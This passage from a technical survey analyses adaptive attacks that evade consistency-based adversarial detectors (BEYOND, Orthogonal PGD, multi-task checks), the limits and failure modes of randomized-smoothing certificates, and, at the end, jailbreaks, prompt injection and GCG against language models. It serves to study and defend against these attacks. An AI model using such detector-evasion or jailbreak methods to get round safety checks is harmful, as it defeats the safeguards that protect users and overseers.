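Only B fools the model and passes the check. Its total is lower than A's if $w$ is above 3.17, and lower than C's if $w$ is below 2.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the search always selects either A, a confident attack that the check flags, or C, a stable image that the model classifies correctly. To a designer who tried many weights, the trade-off between fooling the model and passing the check would look unavoidable.

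The problem is that the loss keeps rewarding progress on each goal after the attacker has met it. If negative values counted as zero, the totals would be 5w, 0 and 4, and B would have the lowest for any positive w. The Carlini-Wagner loss already limits its classifier term this way.

### A stability penalty that works against the attack

The adaptive attack that Kalita and Singh ran on their consistency check was a weighted one of this kind. It maximises

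$$\text{CE}(x', y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\Big[\text{CE}\big(T_k(x'), \hat y(x')\big) + \big|c(T_k(x')) - c(x')\big|\Big]$$

where $\text{CE}(x', y)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives class $y$, $T_k$ is a transformation, $\hat y(x')$ is the model's current answer, $c$ is its confidence and λ is the weight on stability. They ran 20 steps of PGD on four CIFAR-10 networks. For JPEG compression they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and the attacker's noise differed from the defender's.

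Until the image crosses the boundary, the penalty protects the right answer, and the formula shows how strongly. At the start, $\hat y(x') = y$, and the copies get nearly the same probabilities as the image itself. If they got exactly the same ones, the expression would reduce to

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE}(x', y)$$

With λ = 0, the attack is ordinary PGD. With λ = 1, the two parts cancel, and the attack has to rely on small differences between the image and its copies. With λ = 5, the factor is −4, so the attack makes the model more confident in the right answer.

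The failed attacks make the detection figures hard to read. The AUROC compares clean images with attacked ones, and Kalita and Singh do not restrict it to attacks that worked. If a share $s$ of attacks succeed, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A = s\,A_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{failure}}$$

Since $A_{\text{failure}}$ must lie between 0 and 1, the published figures limit what the AUROC for successful attacks alone could be. The last column gives that range:

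| Budget | λ | Attacks that change the answer | AUROC, all attacked images | Possible AUROC, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0 to 1 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0 to 0.56 |

The 0.09 at 4/255 therefore does not show how well the check detects successful attacks, which are the ones that matter. Even at λ = 1, the check might detect them very well or hardly at all.

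The last row is more useful because it shows that, at least for some starting images, there are images within the 8/255 budget that both fool the model and look stable. At that budget, the check's AUROC on the few attacks that succeeded with λ = 5 was at most about 0.56, so it could barely tell them from clean images, if at all. It is unclear how many such images exist, because the attack was so poor at finding them. Kalita and Singh say that a stronger or differently weighted attack might break the trade-off, and they claim no robustness.

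### Working on one goal at a time

Bryniarski and colleagues designed Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent to avoid the fixed weight. It comes in two versions.

At each step, the selective version tries to fool either the classifier or the detector. It targets the classifier while the image is classified correctly and the detector once the image is misclassified, returning to the classifier if a step restores the right answer. Applied to Kalita and Singh's check, this would switch on the stability penalty only after the image was misclassified, when the penalty no longer helps preserve the correct classification.

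The orthogonal version changes the direction of each step so that progress on one goal does not undo the other. Let $g_c$ be the direction that most helps to fool the classifier and $g_d$ the direction that most helps to fool the detector. When working on the detector, the attack removes the part of $g_d$ that lies along $g_c$:

$$g_d^{\perp} = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c$$

A sufficiently small step along $g_d^{\perp}$ leaves the classifier's loss unchanged. Suppose an image had only two pixels, with $g_c = (1, 0)$ and $g_d = (-2, 1)$. Adding the two gives (−1, 1), which undoes progress against the classifier. Giving $g_d$ a weight of 0.1 produces (0.8, 0.1), a step on which the detector's gradient has little influence. The orthogonal step is (0, 1), which helps against the detector without undoing progress against the classifier. A weight of 0.5 would give the same direction,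 but the right weight changes from step to step as the gradients change.

Bryniarski and colleagues used the method against four published detection defences and reduced the accuracy of each to 0%, with a detection rate of 0%.

The method still needs a gradient for both goals, so if a check counts agreeing copies, the attacker would have to replace the count with probabilities, as Salman and colleagues did for votes. Defenders can also use such attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains the detector against an attacker who keeps altering images to evade it.

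### BEYOND

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, built a detector called BEYOND in which a second network examines the copies. This network is self-supervised: its designers trained it without class labels, to give similar internal representations to altered versions of the same image. He, Yang and colleagues then added a layer that turns its representations into class labels. The check works as follows:

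1. Make 50 copies of the input by cropping, mirroring, shifting the colours and converting to greyscale.
2. Count how many copies the second network assigns to the class that the main classifier gave the input.
3. Count how many copies have a representation close to the input's own, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Flag the input if either count is too low.

The label count differs from an ordinary agreement rate because it compares one network's label for the input with another network's labels for the copies. It will usually detect an attack that fools only the main classifier. However, the two networks also disagree on clean images. On ImageNet, the main classifier was right 80.9% of the time and the second network 68.3%, so they must label at least 12.6% of clean images differently. To keep false alarms at 5%, the label threshold must be loose enough to accept many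 of those images.

Against attackers unaware of it, BEYOND had an AUROC of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 0.02. At a fixed false alarm rate and a budget of 8/255, its detection rates were lower:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% false alarms | CIFAR-10, 3% false alarms | ImageNet, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 86.2% | 76.4% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 69.5% | 89.8% |
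| Carlini-Wagner | 91.5% | 85.3% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 88.3% | 84.3% |

Reducing BEYOND's false alarm rate by two percentage points raised the share of PGD attacks it missed on CIFAR-10 from 17% to 31%.

### Whether BEYOND's two tests conflict

He, Yang and colleagues argue that an informed attacker cannot easily pass both tests. The attacker's change δ must be large enough to survive cropping and recolouring in order to alter the copies' labels, but they say it must be small to keep the representations similar. Both outputs depend on the same network, so the two gradients should largely cancel.

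The second half of the argument has a gap, because its equations require the copies' representations to stay close to that of the original clean image, which the detector never receives. The detector compares the copies with the input it was given, so the attacker can move that input's representation as far as necessary, provided that the copies' representations move with it. A genuine photograph of a dog passes both tests however much it differs from the attacker's photograph of a cat. The goals can therefore conflict only because the attacker's budget is limited. He, Yang and colleagues themselves found that an attacker with a large budget can meet both goals, and their own adaptive attack completely broke the detector at budgets above 16/255.

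The measurements in the 2022 version of *Be Your Own Neighborhood* also show less conflict between the attacker's two goals than the argument implies. With a step size of 0.01, the goals pushed a pixel in opposite directions 55.7% of the time at the smallest budget and 48.5% at the largest. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half the pixels, and two directly opposed ones on all of them. If a share $q$ of the signs differ, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of signs is $1 - 2q$, which here ranges from −0.11 to 0.03. Those directions are close to perpendicular, so an attacker should be able to make progress on one goal with little harm to the other.

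The designers' first adaptive attack minimised the main classifier's loss for a chosen wrong class, plus the second network's average loss on the copies, minus α times the copies' average similarity to the input. BEYOND keeps its copies fixed, so the attacker knew exactly which ones to use.

| α | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
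| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

They used α = 1 for their other tests because it gave the lowest AUROC. On CIFAR-10, though, α = 1 and α = 10 gave almost equal results, and they tested no values in between. A weight between 1 and 10 may work better, and the best one probably differs from image to image.

Using more copies helped the defence against ordinary PGD but made the adaptive attack more effective. He, Yang and colleagues suggest that larger sets are less varied, and that the many similar copies in them help the attacker.

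### BEYOND against Orthogonal PGD

They also ran both versions of Orthogonal PGD. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which each defence withstood the attack, at a 5% false alarm rate. The DLA detector reads the classifier's inner layers, SID looks for inconsistent sensitivity after a transformation, and Trapdoor plants patterns in the model to lure attackers.

| Defence | 0.01, orthogonal | 0.01, selective | 8/255, orthogonal | 8/255, selective |
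|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 79.6% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trapdoor | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| BEYOND with adversarial training | 96.3% | 95.8% | 94.5% | 91.5% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.01, BEYOND did much better than the other detectors. At the common budget of 8/255, which is about three times larger, it failed on 92% of images under the selective attack. Even when BEYOND was allowed to flag half of all clean images, it withstood the orthogonal attack on only 48.2% of images and the selective attack on 40.4%. Flagging half of all inputs at random would have stopped at least 50% of the attacks.

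The much higher figures in the last row, above 90%, are for a main classifier that had adversarial training, which makes it harder to fool even without a detector. He, Yang and colleagues also tested four combinations of BEYOND and adversarial training against AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and these withstood it on only 81% to 84% of images. An attacker who knows about a detector can always use an attack that ignores it, so the informed attack should do at least as well as AutoAttack. Unless the two tests used different thresholds or sets of images, the figures above 90% mostly reflect a weak attack. Combining BEYOND with adversarial training did improve on adversarial training alone, which withstood AutoAttack on 62% to 66% of images.

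### Comparing two vision tasks

A detector can also compare the outputs of two models that do different jobs on the same, unaltered image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, do this for the cameras of self-driving cars. One model draws a box around each object, and the other traces its outline. The detector counts a match if both models find an object in roughly the same place and give it the same label. If the models find $N_1$ and $N_2$ objects and $M$ of these match, the consistency score works out as

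$$\frac{2M}{N_1 + N_2}$$

With ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. The detector flags an image whose score is too low.

Chen and colleagues attacked one model at a time, using PGD with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 driving scenes. The best pairs of models had similar architectures and reached an AUROC of 0.999. An attack on one model in such a pair caused both to detect nonexistent objects, but the objects differed between the two.

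Their adaptive attack tries to fool both models and make the outputs match. It combines the goals in one weighted sum:

$$\beta\,L_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)(L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{outline}})$$

The AUROC fell as β rose, and it was still 0.95 at β = 0.995. The table shows what different attacks did to the models' accuracy, measured as mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, and to the average consistency score:

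| Images | Box accuracy | Outline accuracy | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the box model | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Attack on both, rewarding consistency | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack was probably far from the strongest available. $L_{\text{con}}$ measures the similarity of the models' raw proposals, before each model discards its duplicates, whereas the detector counts matches among the final objects. The attack could therefore make the proposals more similar without producing more matches. It also destroyed nearly all of both models' accuracy. An attacker could do much less damage to make the models more consistent, and a selective attack of this kind would be an obvious next test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their loss function could be improved.

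The adaptive test also seems to have left out the recommended kind of pair. Its clean accuracies match those of a box model and an outline model with different types of backbone, the part of a network that extracts features. Two similar models might be easier to steer towards the same wrong answer, since one change to the image tends to affect both. If so, the pairs that best detect an uninformed attacker would be a poor choice against an informed one.

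An attacker may not need to disturb the whole scene. If both models would normally find the same ten objects and the attacker hides one pedestrian from the box model alone, the score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. Hiding the pedestrian from both models leaves a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues tested a printed stop sign designed to fool the box model. The outline model still found the sign, and the detector raised an alarm. A single missing object lowers the score much more in a scene with few objects than in a crowded one.

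Even an AUROC of 0.95 does not determine what share of adversarial images the detector would catch at a tolerable false alarm rate. The detector processes 20 images per second, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce one false alarm every five seconds on average.

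## What can be proved about neighbourhood checks

Testing a defence against particular attacks cannot rule out a better one. But when the defence takes a majority vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, it is provably robust to every possible attack up to a distance the defender can calculate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved on two earlier proofs and showed that no larger distance can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

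### The vote and when it abstains

Randomised smoothing turns a plain model $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which answers with the class that $f$ gives most often under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cao's region-based vote does the same with a hypercube in place of Gaussian noise. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defence estimates the answer from samples:

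1. Run the model on $n$ noisy copies of the input.
2. Count the votes for the two most common classes, $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split $n_A + n_B$ tosses at least this unevenly. If the probability is at most α, return the most common class. Otherwise abstain.

The chance of returning a class other than $g(x)$ is then at most α. With two classes, 100 copies and α = 0.001, a class needs at least 67 votes to be returned.

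On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions from 12% of images to 1%. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because $g$ was wrong on most of the images on which the procedure had abstained.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause abstentions. If a small change to the input cuts the true class's share of the votes to 60%, $g$ is still right, but a vote of 100 copies abstains about nine times in ten.

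### The certified radius

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class under noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer at every point within an L2 distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

If "cat" has 80% of the votes, the radius is 0.84σ when "dog" has the other 20%, and 1.24σ when no other class has more than 5%.

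The idea of the proof is to ask how badly the model could behave, given only its vote shares. Suppose there are two classes and 95% of the noisy copies of $x$ are cats. Someone who wanted the vote to change after a shift δ could design the model freely, as long as it answered "dog" on only 5% of the noise around $x$. They would put those "dog" answers where they gain the most votes after the shift, which means at points that are much likelier under the shifted noise than under the original noise. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible model therefore answers "dog" everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With that boundary, the share of cats after the shift is

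$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and it stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, so this is the same as $R$.

The flat-boundary model gave the same formula for the distance to the plain model's boundary, but only under the assumption that the boundary is flat. The guarantee for the vote holds for a boundary of any shape, because a flat one is the worst case. The vote can also be far more stable than the proof guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a model whose vote is the same everywhere, although the certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero.

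The certificate applies to the vote, not to the plain model. The model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of Ford and colleagues' panda image as "miniature poodle". If it had classified all the others as "panda", the vote would have had a certified radius of 0.25, even though an attack changed the plain model's answer at a distance of 0.024.

### How many samples a certificate needs

To certify an answer, the defence uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then draws $n$ fresh ones to estimate that class's share, $p_A$. Measuring the share on the copies used to pick the winner would tend to overstate it. The defence then calculates a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most α. It assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so the radius becomes $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. If the bound is at most one half, the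 defence abstains.

Suppose that all 100 fresh copies agree and α is 0.001. If the true share were $p$, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be $p^{100}$. This falls to 0.001 at

$$p = 0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$$

so the defence can rule out any lower share at the chosen error rate. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.933)$ is about 1.5, the radius is 1.5σ. A single dissenting copy would reduce it to about 1.35σ.

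Even when every copy agrees, the radius grows slowly with the number of samples:

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

With 100,000 samples, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. Resubmitting an input makes this worse because a thousand attempts at an error rate of 0.1% produce at least one false certificate with probability 63%. But the error rate is easier to reduce than *LipNeXt* suggests. When all the sampled copies agree, the number needed to certify a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), where α is the error rate, so reducing α from one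 in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies.

### What larger noise costs

The radius is proportional to σ, so a defender who wants a large one needs strong noise. An ordinary model is bad at classifying very noisy images, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise added. Accuracy still fell. Each cell below gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the vote classified correctly with at least the stated radius:

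| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a radius above 0.95, however clear the vote.

Larger images tolerate more noise because a viewer or a model can average over neighbouring pixels. Doubling an image's width and height lets the defender double σ and therefore the radius. But the L2 length of a given L∞ budget also doubles, so the defender gains nothing against an attacker with an L∞ budget.

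In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each input. An attacker might alter an image so that the defence picks a different level, which would invalidate the proof. They therefore choose the level by a second noisy vote with its own certified radius, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. This takes about 60% more time. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, their classifier was right on 45% of images, compared with 57% for the best fixed noise level they tested. At 1.75, the figures were 8.8% and 7.3%. The method suits a defender who wants some protection at every radius, but a fixed level may work better for one who knows which radius matters.

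### Current certified accuracies

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from removing the noise before classification. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The cleaned copies can still differ from real photographs in ways that mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that makes the cleaned copies especially misleading and train the classifier on the resulting copies.

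| Images and radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% | 47% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

These figures use the best noise level for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of them. The 2025 ImageNet results come from 100 images, so their standard error is four or five percentage points.

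The certified L2 radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack papers. On ImageNet images of the usual 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 3.0 covers an L∞ budget of just under 2/255. On CIFAR-10, covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, where the classifier of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of about 9%. In the BEYOND tests, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers withstood AutoAttack at that budget on 62% to 66% of images. Some of this gap may be due to attacks that nobody has found yet, but much of it probably comes from using an L2 proof against an L∞ attacker.

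Certificates also require a lot of computation for a system that receives mostly clean inputs. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the sampling with a faster test calibrated on clean images. On ImageNet, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 model runs per image certified 70% of images at a radius of 0.14. The faster test certified 56% with 51 runs, including 50 to choose the label.

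The guarantee that takes less computation is that, on average, the test will approve an answer changed by an attack on at most 5% of future inputs. Unlike the conformal thresholds for clean images, this limit also covers altered inputs, because the calibration allows for the worst change within the radius. It does not protect any particular image, so an attacker who can choose which clean image to start from could look for ones on which the test fails.

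### Stable but wrong

A certificate shows that the vote's answer is stable around the input the defence received, which may already be adversarial. If the vote classifies an altered image of a cat as "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5, the certificate proves only that any image the vote classifies as "cat" is at least 0.5 away. An attacker who changes the original image by more than that can still get a wrong answer certified.

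*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) obtains certificates for wrong classes using changes that are large in L2 but hard to notice. Its Shadow Attack sets no L2 limit, but penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, shift the average colour or affect the red, green and blue channels differently. The resulting changes mostly lighten and darken the picture smoothly, like a shadow falling across it. To get a certificate, the attack minimises the model's average loss for a chosen wrong class over 400 noisy copies. The loss is largest on copies that the model does not yet assign to that class, so minimising it tends to bring those copies into agreement with the rest.

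With separate changes allowed in each colour channel, the attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The table compares average certified radii:

| Images and σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
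| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a defender who rejected inputs with small radii would therefore tend to reject clean images before attacked ones. On ImageNet, the attacked images have larger radii on average only at σ = 0.25, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as true throughout. To save time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so the attack may have missed easier targets.

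Certificates that involve no sampling have the same limitation. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks that calculate guaranteed bounds layer by layer, at an L∞ radius of 8/255. The networks certified wrong answers for about 33% of the attacked images, but certified right answers for only about 28% of clean images.

A certificate can help an attacker who wants a small distortion, because it guarantees that no change smaller than the certified radius will alter the prediction. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certified radii to guide an attack and reports a median distortion more than 10% smaller than comparable attacks produce.

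### Certificates that are false

The Shadow Attack leaves every certificate true, but software that implements a correct proof badly can issue false certificates. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they add noise and evaluate a network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits these rounding errors to violate certified guarantees. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) gives a corrected smoothing procedure that adds almost no overhead for images.

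Smoothing also depends on a trustworthy source of noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attackers who can tamper with the random number generator to substitute a different noise distribution. The altered generator still passed the standard randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute.

A simple programming mistake can invalidate a certifier's guarantees. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an existing certifier, which does not use smoothing, approved any input whose logits were all equal, even though a tie is the least stable output a classifier can give. They searched for inputs with all logits at zero and obtained false certificates at any chosen radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models.

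### A guarantee for detectors

Smoothing theory also gives a guarantee for a detector that requires a high agreement rate. Let $q_c(x)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ that the model assigns to class $c$. Salman and colleagues, among others, proved that $\Phi^{-1}(q_c(x))$ changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance that $x$ moves.

Suppose a detector with Gaussian noise requires 95% agreement and accepts a clean photograph of a cat. At most 5% of its noisy copies are "dog", so $\Phi^{-1}(q_{dog})$ is at most −1.645. For an altered version to pass as a dog, this value has to reach +1.645. The attacker must therefore cover a distance of at least

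$$\sigma\,(1.645 + 1.645) = 3.29\,\sigma$$

The flat-boundary model gave the same figure, and the proof shows the figure holds for boundaries of any shape and for every attack. The figure applies to true agreement rates, so a detector that estimates them from a few samples needs a stricter threshold.

Most of the neighbourhoods that defences have used are too small for this guarantee to matter. Gaussian noise about as strong as Cao's CIFAR-10 sampling, with σ = 0.0115, would rule out only perturbations shorter than 0.038. Even on the undefended classifier, the smallest untargeted attacks needed perturbations of length 0.11 on average.

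Ruling out all attacks within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a σ of about 0.53. Sun and colleagues reported that, with σ fixed at 0.5, only 29% to 38% of test images had a radius large enough to imply 95% agreement on the right answer. A detector with this guarantee would flag or misclassify more than 60% of clean images.

### From a detector to a classifier

The detector's guarantee holds up to 3.29σ, twice the 1.645σ within which a 95% vote is certain to keep its answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a factor of two relates the guaranteed distances for detection and classification, whatever methods they use.

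A detector is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance ε if it accepts $x$ with the right answer and, for every image within ε of $x$, either gives the right answer or rejects the image. From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given an image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, return its answer.
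2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved a cat photograph $x$ by at most ε/2 to get $\hat{x}$. The proof takes three steps:

1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the answer is "cat", because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$ and the detector is robust there.
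2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, since the original photograph lies within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it.
3. The search may find a different image $x'$, but $x'$ is at most ε/2 from $\hat{x}$, which is at most ε/2 from $x$. So $x'$ is within ε of $x$, and any answer the detector accepts there is "cat".

Error-correcting codes work the same way: a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

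The classifier is impractical because of the search in the second step. This search has to find an accepted image among an enormous number of candidates, and no known method does this reliably for a neural network in a reasonable time.

Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, which rejects an input if the classifier gives a different answer for any image within ε/2 of it. This detector is a neighbourhood check that examines every neighbour instead of a sample. If it accepted a cat image altered by at most ε as "dog", the classifier would have to answer "dog" at the midpoint between the altered image and the original. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of the original, where the robust classifier answers "cat", so the detector cannot accept the altered image as "dog".

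### What the reduction implies for published detectors

Tramèr used the reduction to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up its false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors to get a lower bound on its claimed accuracy under attack, then compared this with the accuracy of the best known robust classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 implied a classifier better than any known at the time, although none of their designers had claimed this. The detectors by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had two of the largest gaps.

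| Detector | Images and ε | Claimed accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, which would explain the excess. Raghuram and colleagues did try adaptive attacks. On MNIST they allowed an L2 distortion of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from one digit to the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker could often replace the image with a real example of the wrong class, so Tramèr concludes that their attack must have been far from the strongest possible.

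The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two detectors that passed this comparison, but logit matching later reduced its detection rate to zero. A claim can therefore be plausible and still be false, although implausibility is a reason to look for a stronger attack.

The same reasoning applies to newer detectors such as VoteAlign. If VoteAlign detected every attack at 3/255 as well as it detects attacks not designed to evade it, the reduction would turn it into a classifier that kept nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy under attacks at 1.5/255. Wan and Yang's tests do not support a claim that strong.

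Detectors and classifiers have similar accuracies when the accuracies are proved instead of measured. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### What the reduction leaves open

The reduction does not prove that the twelve claims are false. A detector could be as good as claimed if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they can, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power, and the reduction needs no extra data. But nobody has ruled it out, and he thinks this method is unlikely to yield an efficient reduction. In practice, detection could therefore still be easier than classification by more than the factor of two.

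*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a related result for attackers and defenders whose computing resources differ by a quadratic factor. With a gap this large, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all such defenders. This need not hold with a smaller gap for tasks in which a model generates its output.

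The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. No such measure is in common use for adversarial patches, such as stickers that change one part of an image completely. Researchers usually describe a patch by the size of the single block of pixels it covers, and two small patches in opposite corners do not fit inside one block of twice the size. It is an open question whether detecting patches is as hard as classifying patched images correctly.

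## Agreement checks on prompts to language models

A language model writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Attackers care most about the boundary between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the model reads while working for someone else.

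Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), a well-known automated jailbreak, adds a string of apparently random characters to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string until the model complies. Like a minimal adversarial image, the string is closely tuned to one exact input and often fails after a small change. Agreement checks on prompts are designed to exploit this fragility.

### Neighbourhoods made of text

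A text neighbourhood is a set of prompts made from the original by changing characters, dropping words or rephrasing sentences. Its size is the share of the text that changes. For a 168-character prompt, a size of 10% means changing 16 characters.

This measure works badly for rephrasing, because a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a defence whose neighbours are all rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. A simple way to make such a neighbour is to ask a model to paraphrase the text, as in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025).

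A defender can change a pixel imperceptibly, but the smallest possible change to a text is one character, which can be enough to alter the meaning. Adding a zero turns a question about 10 mg of a drug into one about 100 mg. Deleting "not" from "Which of these mushrooms are not poisonous?" reverses the question. The correct answer changes too, so disagreement between the answers to the original and edited prompts does not indicate an attack.

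Rewriting whole sentences can also cause false alarms. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of altering prompts and flagged a prompt if the answers to its altered versions diverged. Replacing words with synonyms caused false alarms on 28% of harmless prompts, and translating the prompt into another language and back did so on 21%. They attribute these false alarms to subtle shifts in meaning.

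### Judging whether answers agree

Written answers are harder to compare than class labels because two answers can use different words to say the same thing. A defence therefore needs a rule or a second model to compare them. The rule that takes the least compute is to search each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Other defences use a second language model to judge each answer, or convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure the distance between those lists.

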